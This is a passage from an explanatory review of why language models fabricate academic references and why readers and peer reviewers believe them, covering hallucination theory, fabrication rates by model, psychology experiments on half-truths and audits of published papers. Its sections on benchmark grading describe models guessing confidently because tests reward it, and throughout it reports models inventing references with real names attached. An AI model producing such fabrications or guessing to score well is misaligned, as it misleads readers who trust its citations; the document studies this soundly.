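The researchers then searched nearly 1.8 million neurons, the model's small internal units, and selected between 30 and 224 for each field whose activity best predicted errors in it. Switching off the neurons for title errors raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off those for author errors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same method barely changed DOI accuracy and lowered year and venue accuracy. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy in every field.

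Each test used only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers multiplied the selected neurons' activity by four, accuracy fell in all five targeted fields, and title accuracy dropped to 4.7%. These neurons can clearly cause errors, but switching them off is not yet a reliable way to prevent errors.

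### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain more generally why models guess. In one example, which resembles a fabricated reference, they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three plausible titles, three years and three universities. None of the titles or years was correct.

Their main theorem on such cases concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from a pattern. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

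error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is small if the statements the model rates as likely make up about the same share of its output as of its training text.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, a fifth of them are the only mention of someone's birthday, and δ is zero. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the model must be wrong at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be 90%, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

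The idea behind the theorem goes back to Alan Turing. The share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next thing will be new. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the training data, many other people's birthdays probably don't appear at all. A model that imitates the full range of such text will also produce birthdays for those people, and it can only guess them.

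The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random, independently of the other answers, and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training data has no errors and that later questions resemble those in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors in the data, or several ways of stating a fact, would probably make models err more.

References fit the first assumption poorly because a researcher's field makes some journals and coauthors much more likely than others, and because a request for a paper on sleep has many correct answers. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect fabricated references about obscure work, but it cannot predict how many. It also doesn't describe what a wrong answer will look like, though the Rossi example suggests why one would contain real names.

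The theorem applies most directly to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in their sense.

They argue that models keep guessing after further training largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of a reference then scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. They propose telling the model the penalty for wrong answers in advance. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same guess would score −6 on average,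 and the model should answer only when it was more than 90% sure.

The incentive is real, but the evidence for its effect is indirect. Kalai and colleagues proved that guessing raises a model's expected score under such grading and surveyed the benchmarks, but they did not compare models trained under different rules. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes hallucination to training on human ratings, because it can reward confident answers over "I don't know". However, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which that kind of training reduced hallucination.

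An earlier version of the bound appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which gave references to non-existent articles as an example. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of that earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training data is large enough, unless another assumption about probabilities is added. In the 2025 theorem, by contrast, the term that depends on the amount of data shrinks as the data grows. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines how avoiding such errors may limit a model to a narrow part of what it could correctly write. For example, a model that cited only a hundred famous papers would rarely invent one, but it would be little help with a specialised topic.

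### Much-cited papers and repeated inventions

If models fabricate most where their training data is thin, they should do better on highly cited papers. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) proposes this hypothesis on the grounds that these papers' details appear many times in the training data, so the model can memorise them.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports similar evidence. Across models, the median citation count for confirmed references ranged from about 360 to more than 1,000, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. All ten models also fabricated more when asked for recent work than for foundational work. But this evidence doesn't directly test recall, because models may suggest famous papers more often, and invented papers have no citation counts to compare.

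Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern across topics. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. Each combination of topic and prompt had only one review, so the exact figures could easily change on another run.

Getting a reference right does not mean the model has learned what the paper says. *The origins and veracity of references cited by generative artificial intelligence applications* (2025) tested several models on archaeology by having them fill in missing words from texts, and found no proof that any had taken in the full text of the genuine papers they cited.

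Invented references usually change from one attempt to the next. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 88.9% of the references a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real publication, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Agreement between models was even more informative, with a match rate of 95.6% for titles that three or more models gave and 16.5% for titles that only one gave. Asking again is therefore a useful check, though about one in nine of the repeated references still did not match.

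Models also mostly made up new references rather than reproducing fabrications already in print, although some fakes do spread from one paper to another. For 50 of their 69 passages, Topaz and colleagues had removed a reference they had earlier identified as fake. The models' replacements had little in common with the removed references. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they almost never shared an identifier.

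Invented people can be more persistent than invented papers. 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on names that models repeatedly produce. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" have appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and academic coauthors in hundreds of separate AI-generated documents. Neither name anchors a reference to a real person, but a search for one could now turn up what looks like a publication record.

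### How often models invent references

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The oldest figures in the table, from Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), are now mainly of historical interest.

| Source | Models | What counted as invented | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No such work | 55% and 18% |
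| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | No work with a similar title and authors | 19.9% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Ten commercial models | No close match on title, authors and year | 11.4–56.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Thirteen models | No close match on title | 14.2–94.9% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models from 2023 to 2026 | No matching title | 10.2–98.4% |

The third row probably overstates the problem, because it includes near matches that were probably real papers. With a looser matching threshold, the range falls to 9.3–23.8%. But Xu and colleagues' method undercounts anchored fabrications. They tested the models on 40 areas of computer science and compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors passed.

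Topaz and colleagues provide the most recent data on models working from memory. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, getting every field right in 54.6% of its responses, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest fabrication rate, at 98.4%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. The task may also have been unusually hard, since most of the passages had originally cited a paper that did not exist, and perhaps no real paper fitted them well.

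All these rates apply only when someone asks for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the models also answered 3,030 prompts that did not ask for references, and none of the replies contained a formal one.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports the share of web links that were fabricated, which is the closest available measure of how often models with search invent references, but it tested systems from 2024 and 2025. The study did not systematically measure invented titles or authors, so a false reference with a working link would have passed. There seems to be no comparable figure for the leading models of late 2026, so it is hard to say how often current models with search invent references.

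Models cite far fewer broken links when they check them. Between 4.9% and 16.0% of the links from GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to open, but the share fell below 1% for all three when the researchers gave them a link-testing tool. The smaller GPT-5-nano had the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in some cases for as many as 14 rounds.

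## Whether partial truth makes a false claim more believable

Models often produce false references made of real names, journals and identifiers. For the anchor explanation to hold, those real parts must also make readers more likely to believe the rest. Professional deceivers have long assumed something similar. Szegőfi (2025), in *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, recounts that Ion Pacepa, a Romanian intelligence officer during the Cold War, wrote that disinformation needed a "kernel of truth" to succeed. This is weak evidence, since a deceiver who always includes some truth never learns how the lie would have done without it. Psychologists have tested the idea directly, with results that at first seem to conflict.

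### Three possible mechanisms

Familiar words may make a false claim more believable by making it easier to process. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. A common explanation is that repetition makes the statement easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, describes similar effects that involve no repetition. For example, people rated the proverb "woes unite foes" as truer than "woes unite enemies", probably because the rhyme made it easier to process. Isabel Allende's name might similarly make a sentence about *Tidewater Dreams* feel truer.

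A true statement may also make the reader trust the speaker. Someone who says something the reader knows to be true seems better informed or more honest, so the reader is more likely to believe that person's other claims, including a false one that the true statement does not support.

Readers may also accept a near match. They compare a sentence only roughly with what they know, and if most of it fits, they don't notice the part that is wrong, even though they know the right answer.

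The three mechanisms make different predictions.

| | Ease of processing | Trust in the speaker | Near match |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the true part must be | Familiar, whether or not it is true | Something the reader recognises as true | Most of a fact the reader already knows |
| If different people state the true and false parts | Still works | Fails | Does not apply, as both parts are in one sentence |
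| If the false part is unlike anything the reader knows | Still works | Still works, unless the claim is absurd | Fails |
| Readers most at risk | Those who have met the words before | Those who know little about the speaker | Those who know the subject but read loosely |

### The Moses illusion

The best evidence that people overlook errors close to the truth comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People usually answer "two", even when they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this in 1981, after warning people that some questions might be faulty and impossible to answer. Across four faulty questions, people who knew the relevant facts still gave the tempting answer 52.3% of the time, according to a summary in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). On the Ark question alone, 80%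 missed the error, according to The Conversation.

Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people whether they were true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. When they replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. People miss the wrong name only if it resembles the right one, and they miss it more often when they are focused on another part of the sentence.

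Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the mistake but answer anyway out of politeness to the experimenter. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, each with a "can't say" option. The students gave the tempting answer to 49% of the faulty questions and chose "can't say" for 39%. They chose it for only 11% of the sound questions, so most understood what the option was for. In later experiments, letting people win or lose money depending on their answers weakened the illusion only slightly, so carelessness seems to be a small part of the explanation.

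Some of the students may not have known the facts. But *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) reports that in Speckmann and Unkelbach's second experiment, excluding the questions people could not answer correctly when asked directly lowered the error rate only from 54% to 52%.

In the first two of three experiments by Beucler and colleagues, people answered quickly while doing a second mental task, then answered again with as much time as they liked. Some spotted the error in a question at once. Those who missed it were less confident than they were on questions without errors, even when they had little time to think. They seem to have faintly noticed the mismatch, but not enough to catch the error.

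*The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, although they know he was a jazz musician. A shared surname can keep readers from noticing that the person is wrong, and many citation styles give only a surname and initials. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people caught more errors when errors were more common. Fabricated references are still a small minority in most fields, so readers have little reason to watch for them.

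How easily people can process a sentence may also affect how closely they compare it with what they know. In Song and Schwarz's *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), people were more likely to notice the error in the Moses question when it was printed in a font that was hard to read. But they also gave fewer correct answers to a question with no error in it, so the difficult font made them less willing to trust their first thought, whether or not it was right.

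The Moses illusion is a good model for references that combine a real title with the wrong authors. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the ImageNet paper to Andrej Karpathy, and a deep learning researcher could easily miss the error because Karpathy belongs to the same field as the paper's real authors. The reader is also probably thinking about the sentence that the reference supports, much as people asked about the Ark are thinking about the number of animals.

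The illusion explains *Tidewater Dreams* less well. The book does not exist, so readers cannot half remember it, and those who do not know all of Allende's novels remember no fact that the title contradicts. Reading more closely would not help them spot the error.

### True claims beside false ones

In *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) tested whether a true claim makes an accompanying false one more believable. They had 383 students rate 61 statements, then selected true and false ones that liberals and conservatives judged equally well. They joined pairs of these with "therefore" to make short social media posts. One post began with the true claim that sustainable practices can be costly for businesses and concluded, falsely, that sustainability means choosing the environment over people.

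In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post and rated how truthful and honest it was on a seven-point scale. There were four kinds of post: true then true, true then false, false then true, and false then false. People rated posts that began with a true claim as more truthful than posts that began with a false one, and the kind of post explained about 10% of the variation in ratings. Whether the second half was true or false made no significant difference to the rating, whichever way the post began.

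In the second experiment, which involved 425 people and claims about genetically modified crops, only some participants showed the effect. Barchetti and colleagues measured how profound participants found meaningless sentences such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". Those least impressed by such sentences showed the effect, while the others initially rated all four kinds of post about equally. This is some evidence against the idea that half-truths work mainly on the gullible. The researchers suggest that more discerning readers judge the opening claim and then keep that judgment.

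The experiments often provide only indirect evidence about false claims, because people rated the whole post. A higher rating for "true, therefore false" could mean that they believed the false half more, or that they based their rating on the first half and gave the second little thought. No one rated a false claim on its own, so there is no baseline for measuring a gain in belief.

Szegőfi, Stanciu and Heintz (2026) avoided both problems in *Dressing-up disinformation*. In three online experiments with 817 people in total, they measured belief in the false claim itself, with and without true claims on the same topic. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. The claims concerned art, health, biology and history, and an earlier group had rated the false ones as implausible and the true ones as accurate.

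The table gives the average ratings Szegőfi reports for the false claim, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 6 (completely accurate).

| How people saw the false claim | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Alone | 2.69 |
| After true claims from the same speaker | 3.33 |
| Before true claims from the same speaker | 3.34 |
| After implausible claims from the same speaker | 2.57 |
| After true claims from a different speaker | 2.41 |
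| After implausible claims from a different speaker | 2.39 |

True claims from the same speaker raised the false claim's rating by 0.64 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The average still stayed below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. The true claims made people less sure that the false one was wrong, but did not persuade most of them that it was right.

Several simpler explanations fail. Length was not the reason, because the implausible claims made the message just as long without raising belief in the target claim. The true claims weren't working as arguments either, because they also raised belief in the opposite of each target claim, and the same facts cannot support both. The order of the claims made no difference. The data were almost eight times as likely if order had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested.

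In the last experiment, people could stake up to ten pence on a claim being accurate and triple their stake if it was. They bet on 64.5% of the false claims shown alone and 70.1% of those shown with true ones. People could reasonably bet on a claim they doubted, because at those odds a bet makes money on average if the claim has more than a one in three chance of being true. But the gap suggests that careless answering when nothing is at stake doesn't fully explain the effect.

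The effect vanished when one speaker made the true claims and another made the false one. This is the strongest evidence that trust in the speaker causes the effect, but the one-speaker and two-speaker results came from different experiments, and all the experiments drew on the same six sets of claims. The researchers never asked people how much they trusted the speaker.

### How trust could produce the effect

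Szegőfi and colleagues also simulated readers who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. A simplified version of their model shows that even readers who reason well can be misled in this way.

Suppose that an informed speaker endorses only true claims, while an uninformed speaker endorses half of all claims at random. Let k be the reader's estimate of the chance that the speaker is informed. When the speaker endorses a doubtful claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

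(1 + k)/(1 − k)

When the speaker says something the reader already knows to be true, k rises to

2k/(1 + k)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 25% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 3) and thinks a stranger is as likely as not to be informed (k = 0.5). If the stranger endorses the claim, the odds triple and the probability rises to 50%. If the stranger has also said one thing the reader knows to be true, k rises to 0.67, the odds are multiplied by 5 instead of 3, and the probability rises to 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points higher than without the true statement.

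An extra true statement adds much less for a speaker the reader already trusts. If k starts at 0.95, the claim reaches about 93% without the extra statement and 96% with it. In the full simulations, true claims also helped most when the audience was unsure about the speaker.

The model also matches the other findings. A true statement from someone else leaves k unchanged, so it doesn't make the doubtful claim more believable. The order of the statements makes no difference as long as readers reconsider the doubtful claim after learning more about the speaker.

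### Familiar words without a speaker

McLennan tested the effect of familiarity using claims that were not attributed to a speaker. People read 40 trivia claims and rated how interesting they were. Later they judged 40 claims as true or false, some repeated exactly, some half repeated and some new. For example, someone who had read that the Nile flows northwards might later see the false, half-repeated claim that the Nile is the longest river in Asia.

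| People | Typical delay | Judged true, exact repeats compared with new claims | Judged true, half repeats compared with new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 | 10 minutes | 25 points higher | 4 to 5 points lower |
| 208 | 65 hours | 15 points higher | Between 2 points lower and 3 higher |
| 208 | 61 hours | 13 points higher | Within 1 point |

Exact repetition clearly raised belief in all three experiments, so the method could detect the influence of familiarity. Repeating half of a claim never raised belief significantly, whichever half people had seen before. McLennan lengthened the delay in the second experiment in case people had been rejecting the altered claims because they remembered the originals, but the result was much the same. The third experiment compared half repeats with either exact repeats or new claims, in case mixing all three had hidden an effect. Half repeats still had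 no significant effect, though the margin of error includes a possible gain of several percentage points.

McLennan prefers the explanation that a claim feels true when its parts are already linked in memory. Reading that the Nile flows northwards makes "the Nile" more familiar but does not link it with Asia.

Familiarity may still make a false claim more believable when it is almost identical to one seen before. McLennan describes a 2017 experiment by Silva and colleagues, who changed a single word in claims people had read earlier so that the new versions contradicted the originals. People tested immediately rated the altered claims as less true than new ones, but people tested a week later rated them as more true, presumably because they had forgotten the exact wording of the originals. A fabricated reference could likewise seem more believable if its title differs by only a word or two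 from that of a paper the reader once saw.

### Why the results disagree

McLennan's results on familiarity and those of the dressing-up experiments fit together if recognised truths raise belief but recently seen words do not. McLennan's claims came from no particular speaker, and people had no reason to think that the ones they read first were true. Half of them were false, and McLennan had removed any that nearly everyone judged true or nearly everyone judged false. In the dressing-up experiments, by contrast, people saw the same speaker make the false claim and other claims they could recognise as accurate.

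McLennan's result is also weaker evidence about famous names than it might seem. Claims about the Nile counted as new for people who had not seen it in the first list, even though almost everyone had heard of it before the experiment. The experiment therefore compared well-known names seen in the last few days with well-known names not seen recently. It did not compare a name like Allende's with one the reader had never seen.

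The effect of order is harder to explain. A speaker who makes one true and one false claim has the same record whichever comes first, so order should not matter to a reader who weighs the whole record. Szegőfi and colleagues found that it made no difference, but Barchetti and colleagues found that it did. The most likely reason is that people rated different things in the two studies. When "therefore" joins two claims, the first becomes the basis for the second, so an argument that starts from a falsehood looks bad as a whole even if its conclusion is true. People who rate only the false claim have no such reason to care whether it comes first or second.

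Some readers may also make up their minds about the speaker at the first claim and not reconsider. Barchetti and colleagues propose something like this, that a true opening puts readers in an accepting frame of mind and a false one makes them suspicious, but they did not test it. Repeating their experiment with "also" in place of "therefore" and asking people to rate each half of the post would be a simple way to separate the two explanations.

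On balance, trust explains the pattern better than familiarity does. It accounts for the difference between one speaker and two, the failure of implausible claims to help, and McLennan's result, none of which familiarity easily explains. But no one has yet measured trust, so the case for it is indirect.

If trust is the mechanism, it helps some fabrications more clearly than others. The *Sun-Times* reading list was one message with many claims. Its few real books came last but, going by the dressing-up results, they would have helped the invented ones as much as if they had come first. Likewise, if a reader recognises most of the forty references in a bibliography, two invented ones could seem more credible.

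In both examples, though, the false reference gains credibility from the surrounding references, not from the anchor. A reference with an invented author and journal would also gain credibility from accurate references around it. Trust would favour anchored fabrications over total ones only if readers credited the writer for a real name inside a false reference, as they would for a true statement. That is plausible, since the name shows that the writer knows who works in the field, but the dressing-up experiments did not test it.

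### False messages with the BBC's name on them

An experiment by Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), reported in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, comes closest to testing a real institution as an anchor. They showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a realistic mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it either carried the BBC News logo, web address and a link or named no source. The false messages with the logo were fabrications anchored to the BBC. One false message claimed that the sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version put the figure at 0.1 to 0.2°C.

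People rated each message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with 2 meaning that they were not sure.

| | No source | BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| False message | 1.65 | 1.89 |

The BBC's name raised ratings by about 0.2 points overall, or just under a fifth of a standard deviation. It explained only 0.8% of the variation between people, and even with the logo, false messages were rated, on average, slightly below "not sure". The effect was less than half as large as in the dressing-up experiments, although such different tasks can only be compared roughly.

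Vaccari and colleagues had predicted that the logo would raise belief in false messages more than in true ones, but they found no significant difference. They emphasise that people's responses to false BBC messages were statistically indistinguishable from their responses to true messages. However, the gap between true and false messages was 0.19 points without the logo and 0.13 with it, a small narrowing that could easily be chance. The logo raised belief in both kinds of message, but there is no good evidence that it made people worse at telling them apart.

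Participants also said what they would do next. Those who saw the logo were less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information, and more likely to say they would stay silent. But they were about as likely as the others to say they would check the message online, with averages of 2.25 and 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. The experiment therefore gives little sign that anchors work by discouraging people from looking things up. However, stated intentions are an unreliable guide to behaviour, and the experiment could have missed a small effect.

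These results apply best to fabrications that use an institution's authority to support a factual claim, such as the quotations from imaginary EFF experts, because in both cases a trusted organisation appears to back the statement. But the BBC is an unusually strong anchor because it is the most trusted news source in Britain. A digital rights group or a specialist journal might have less effect on a general audience.

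The results apply less well to references. When a newspaper says Allende wrote *Tidewater Dreams*, the claim comes from the newspaper rather than from her, so the reader has to decide whether to believe the newspaper. Vaccari and colleagues also kept the message on screen for at least 30 seconds and then asked people directly whether it was accurate, while a reader of a scientific paper may not consider whether a cited work exists.

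The comparison was also between the BBC and no source, whereas a total fabrication usually has an invented source. Vaccari and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people found news from established outlets more credible than news from fictitious ones. Other work they describe found weaker effects. In one experiment, people rated headlines as equally plausible however visible the publisher's name was. In another, in Hong Kong, naming the source of a WhatsApp news story made no difference across the whole sample.

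### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments held an invented work constant and varied only whether its named author was real and known to the reader. Researchers could test this fairly easily by inventing thirty paper titles in one field and attributing each to a leading figure, a real but obscure researcher, or an invented person with an equally ordinary name. Each reader would see every title once, mixed in with real references, and estimate the chance that the paper exists. Different readers would see the same title with different kinds of author, so any difference in belief would come from the name. Afterwards, they would ask each reader which names they had recognised.

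If recognising an author's name makes a paper more believable, readers should believe papers attributed to famous authors most, and those attributed to obscure or invented authors about equally. If names make no difference, readers should believe all three about equally. Real authors whom nobody recognises are especially informative because the reference is anchored to a real person but readers can't tell. If only recognised names help, many anchored fabrications are no more believable to most readers than total ones.

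A fourth group of titles could name famous people from the wrong field. If famous names help because they are easy to process, these should help too, but readers who judge by plausibility should be more doubtful. This control matters because plausibility has a strong effect of its own. In *Covid-19 disinformation*, Hameleers reports experiments in which false claims were most credible when they stayed close to the facts. A real name in the right field might help an invented paper only by making its existence more plausible.

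The readers should include specialists as well as students. A specialist who knows a colleague's work well may be more suspicious of an unfamiliar title under that colleague's name than under a stranger's, so the real name could make the fabrication easier to catch.

The experiment should also let readers spend a little time looking up any reference they choose, and record which ones they look up. A famous name might raise belief without reducing checking, as the BBC's seems to have done, and the anchor explanation depends on what happens when people can check. If the effect were as small as the BBC's, an experiment comparing two separate groups would need about 500 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it, though it would need fewer if each reader judged many titles.

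## Whether readers and peer reviewers check references at all

A quick search would expose most invented references, so how much an anchor matters depends on how often anyone searches. Two experiments recorded how readers treated the sources attached to AI answers. The evidence about researchers and peer reviewers is less direct and comes from a survey and from fabrications that remain in published papers.

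### Readers of AI answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the reader moved the mouse over it. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got addresses drawn at random from other participants' questions.

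The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but the detailed results give little support for that. Relevant citations raised the rating by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so random citations gained about 0.13 points over no citations. The standard error of that gain, estimated roughly from the group sizes, is about 0.11, so the gain could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is greater, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people.

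Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), though 42% of participants did so at least once. This is a generous measure of checking, since it counts glancing at an address without opening the page.

In the study by Ding and colleagues, people tended to give lower ratings to answers whose citations they looked at. Nobody was assigned to check citations, so the cause is unclear. People may have looked because they already doubted the answer, or started doubting it because of what they saw. Looking at a random address did not lower their trust in later answers, which slightly favours the first explanation. If doubt does prompt checking, a famous name could make readers less likely to look up a fabrication.

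In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a larger, preregistered experiment that tested wrong or invented references. They showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI had written to nine search queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw them without. The references raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a very small effect.

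Each person in the first group saw some answers with their original references and others in which Li and Aral had replaced one reference with a broken, wrong or invented one. Trust in the altered answers was 0.02 points lower, which was not a significant difference. Li and Aral conclude in their abstract that references raise trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated.

This was a mild test, however. Only one reference changed in each altered answer, so the others could still be sound. Nothing changed for two of the nine queries, because Google's references already included hallucinated ones. The result fits with nobody clicking, but also with people clicking a good link and stopping there. The median participant finished the survey in about eleven minutes, or little more than a minute per answer, which left little time to read linked pages.

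People who saw references clicked more than people who saw none, as expected, since only they had references to click. They also spent longer on each answer, so the references do not seem to have reassured them enough to move on sooner. The BBC's logo likewise had little effect on whether people said they would check a message online.

### What researchers say they check

Participants in an online study have little reason to check a source, but researchers have more because they publish their references under their own names. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in computer science, and analysed 94 responses. Thirty of the respondents answered questions about how they review other people's papers.

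| Question to reviewers | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do you check the reference list? | 7 carefully, 18 by skimming, 5 not at all |
| What do you look for? (several answers allowed) | 28 missing related work, 10 whether the papers exist, 10 correct details, 5 excessive self-citation |
| Have you clicked a DOI to verify that a paper exists? | 2 frequently, 13 occasionally, 9 rarely, 6 never |
| Have you ever suspected a submission of containing fake references? | 6 yes, 24 no |

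The paper's headline figure, that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references, combines the 18 who skim them with the 5 who do not look at them. With only 30 reviewers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

The second row is more informative because it shows that nearly all the reviewers look for papers that the authors should have cited but did not. Someone doing this scans the list for familiar names and titles, and has little reason to question the entries. A real name might help a fabrication pass at this point, but an invented one might pass just as easily.

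As authors, 65 of the 75 respondents who use AI tools said they always verify a reference that an AI gives them. Xu and colleagues contrast this with the 39 of 94 respondents who had pasted a ready-made reference from the internet without checking it, and call the difference a "verification gap". But the two answers are compatible, because only the first is limited to AI suggestions, and 26 of the 39 said they did it rarely. A clearer sign of carelessness is that 13 of the 75 AI users had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading the full text.

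This evidence relies on what volunteers say about themselves, and people who skip checks are probably less willing to say so. Errors that spread from paper to paper are better evidence because they show what people did. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three leading AI conferences that gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known 2020 paper on making image classifiers more robust. They traced the error to a likely source, the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews, so a language model need not have been involved. The correct title is on the paper's first page, but 16 groups of authors and presumably several dozen reviewers let the wrong one through.

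### Fabricated references in published papers

Audits of published papers count the fabrications that authors, reviewers and editors did not remove. The audits differ in what they look for.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references. Some real works are missing from every database, so a title with no match may still be real. The researchers therefore measured how common unmatched titles were before language models spread, and attributed the later excess to AI. If 1.0% of titles had no match before and 1.4% had none afterwards, for example, they would estimate that AI had fabricated 0.4% of references. This method estimates how many references are fabricated, but not which ones.

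In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) used software to find suspicious titles and then checked them by hand, as did Xu and colleagues. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker, a program that also compares authors. Topaz and colleagues audited published biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, and Denny and colleagues summarise that audit.

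| Audit | Papers examined | What counted as fabricated or invalid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers and preprints from four large collections, 2020–2025 | No work with that title, beyond the rate before language models | About 147,000 references in 2025, if the trend to August continued |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers with more than 125 million references | Failure of automated checks against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar | A substantial rise from 2023 to early 2026 |
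| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | No close match on title, then untraceable or seriously wrong when checked by hand | 739 references in 604 papers (1.07%), with 1.61% of papers affected in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences, 2024–2025 | No close match on title, then no such work or at least two wrong details when checked by hand | 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025 |
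| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from three AI conferences and one security conference | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | Two or more likely cases in about 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security |

Three of these audits, by Zhao and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Sakai and colleagues, accept any reference whose title exists, so they would have accepted the "Programming Is Hard" reference despite its wrong authors. Sakai and colleagues compared authors and venues by hand, but only for references whose titles the software had already flagged.

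Title searches do catch the other common kind of anchored fabrication, an invented title under a real author's name. But the audits count these together with references that are entirely made up, so no one can tell from their totals whether anchored fabrications get through more often.

Audits that check only titles could be missing many fabrications. Of the 30 that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 paired a real title with the wrong authors, though the proportion may differ elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues consider real titles with wrong details a relatively minor problem, which is hard to reconcile with this result or with Topaz and colleagues' finding that models got the author list right for only about half of the real papers they identified.

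The broader definition may partly explain why Russinovich and colleagues report a much higher rate than Xu and colleagues. False alarms in automated counts may be another reason. When people checked the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software had flagged, they found only 29% to be invalid.

The audits can also undercount in less obvious ways:

- Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented work that has already spread could therefore count as real.
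- Sakai and colleagues examined only references that mentioned arXiv, a large preprint site, or a conference in their own field.
- Xu and colleagues rechecked 400 references that their software had accepted and found nothing wrong. With a sample of that size, the true rate of missed cases could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 16,000 of the 2.2 million references.

Not every invalid reference comes from AI. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.85% of papers from 2020, before chatbots were in general use. The rate stayed below 1% until 2024, then jumped in 2025.

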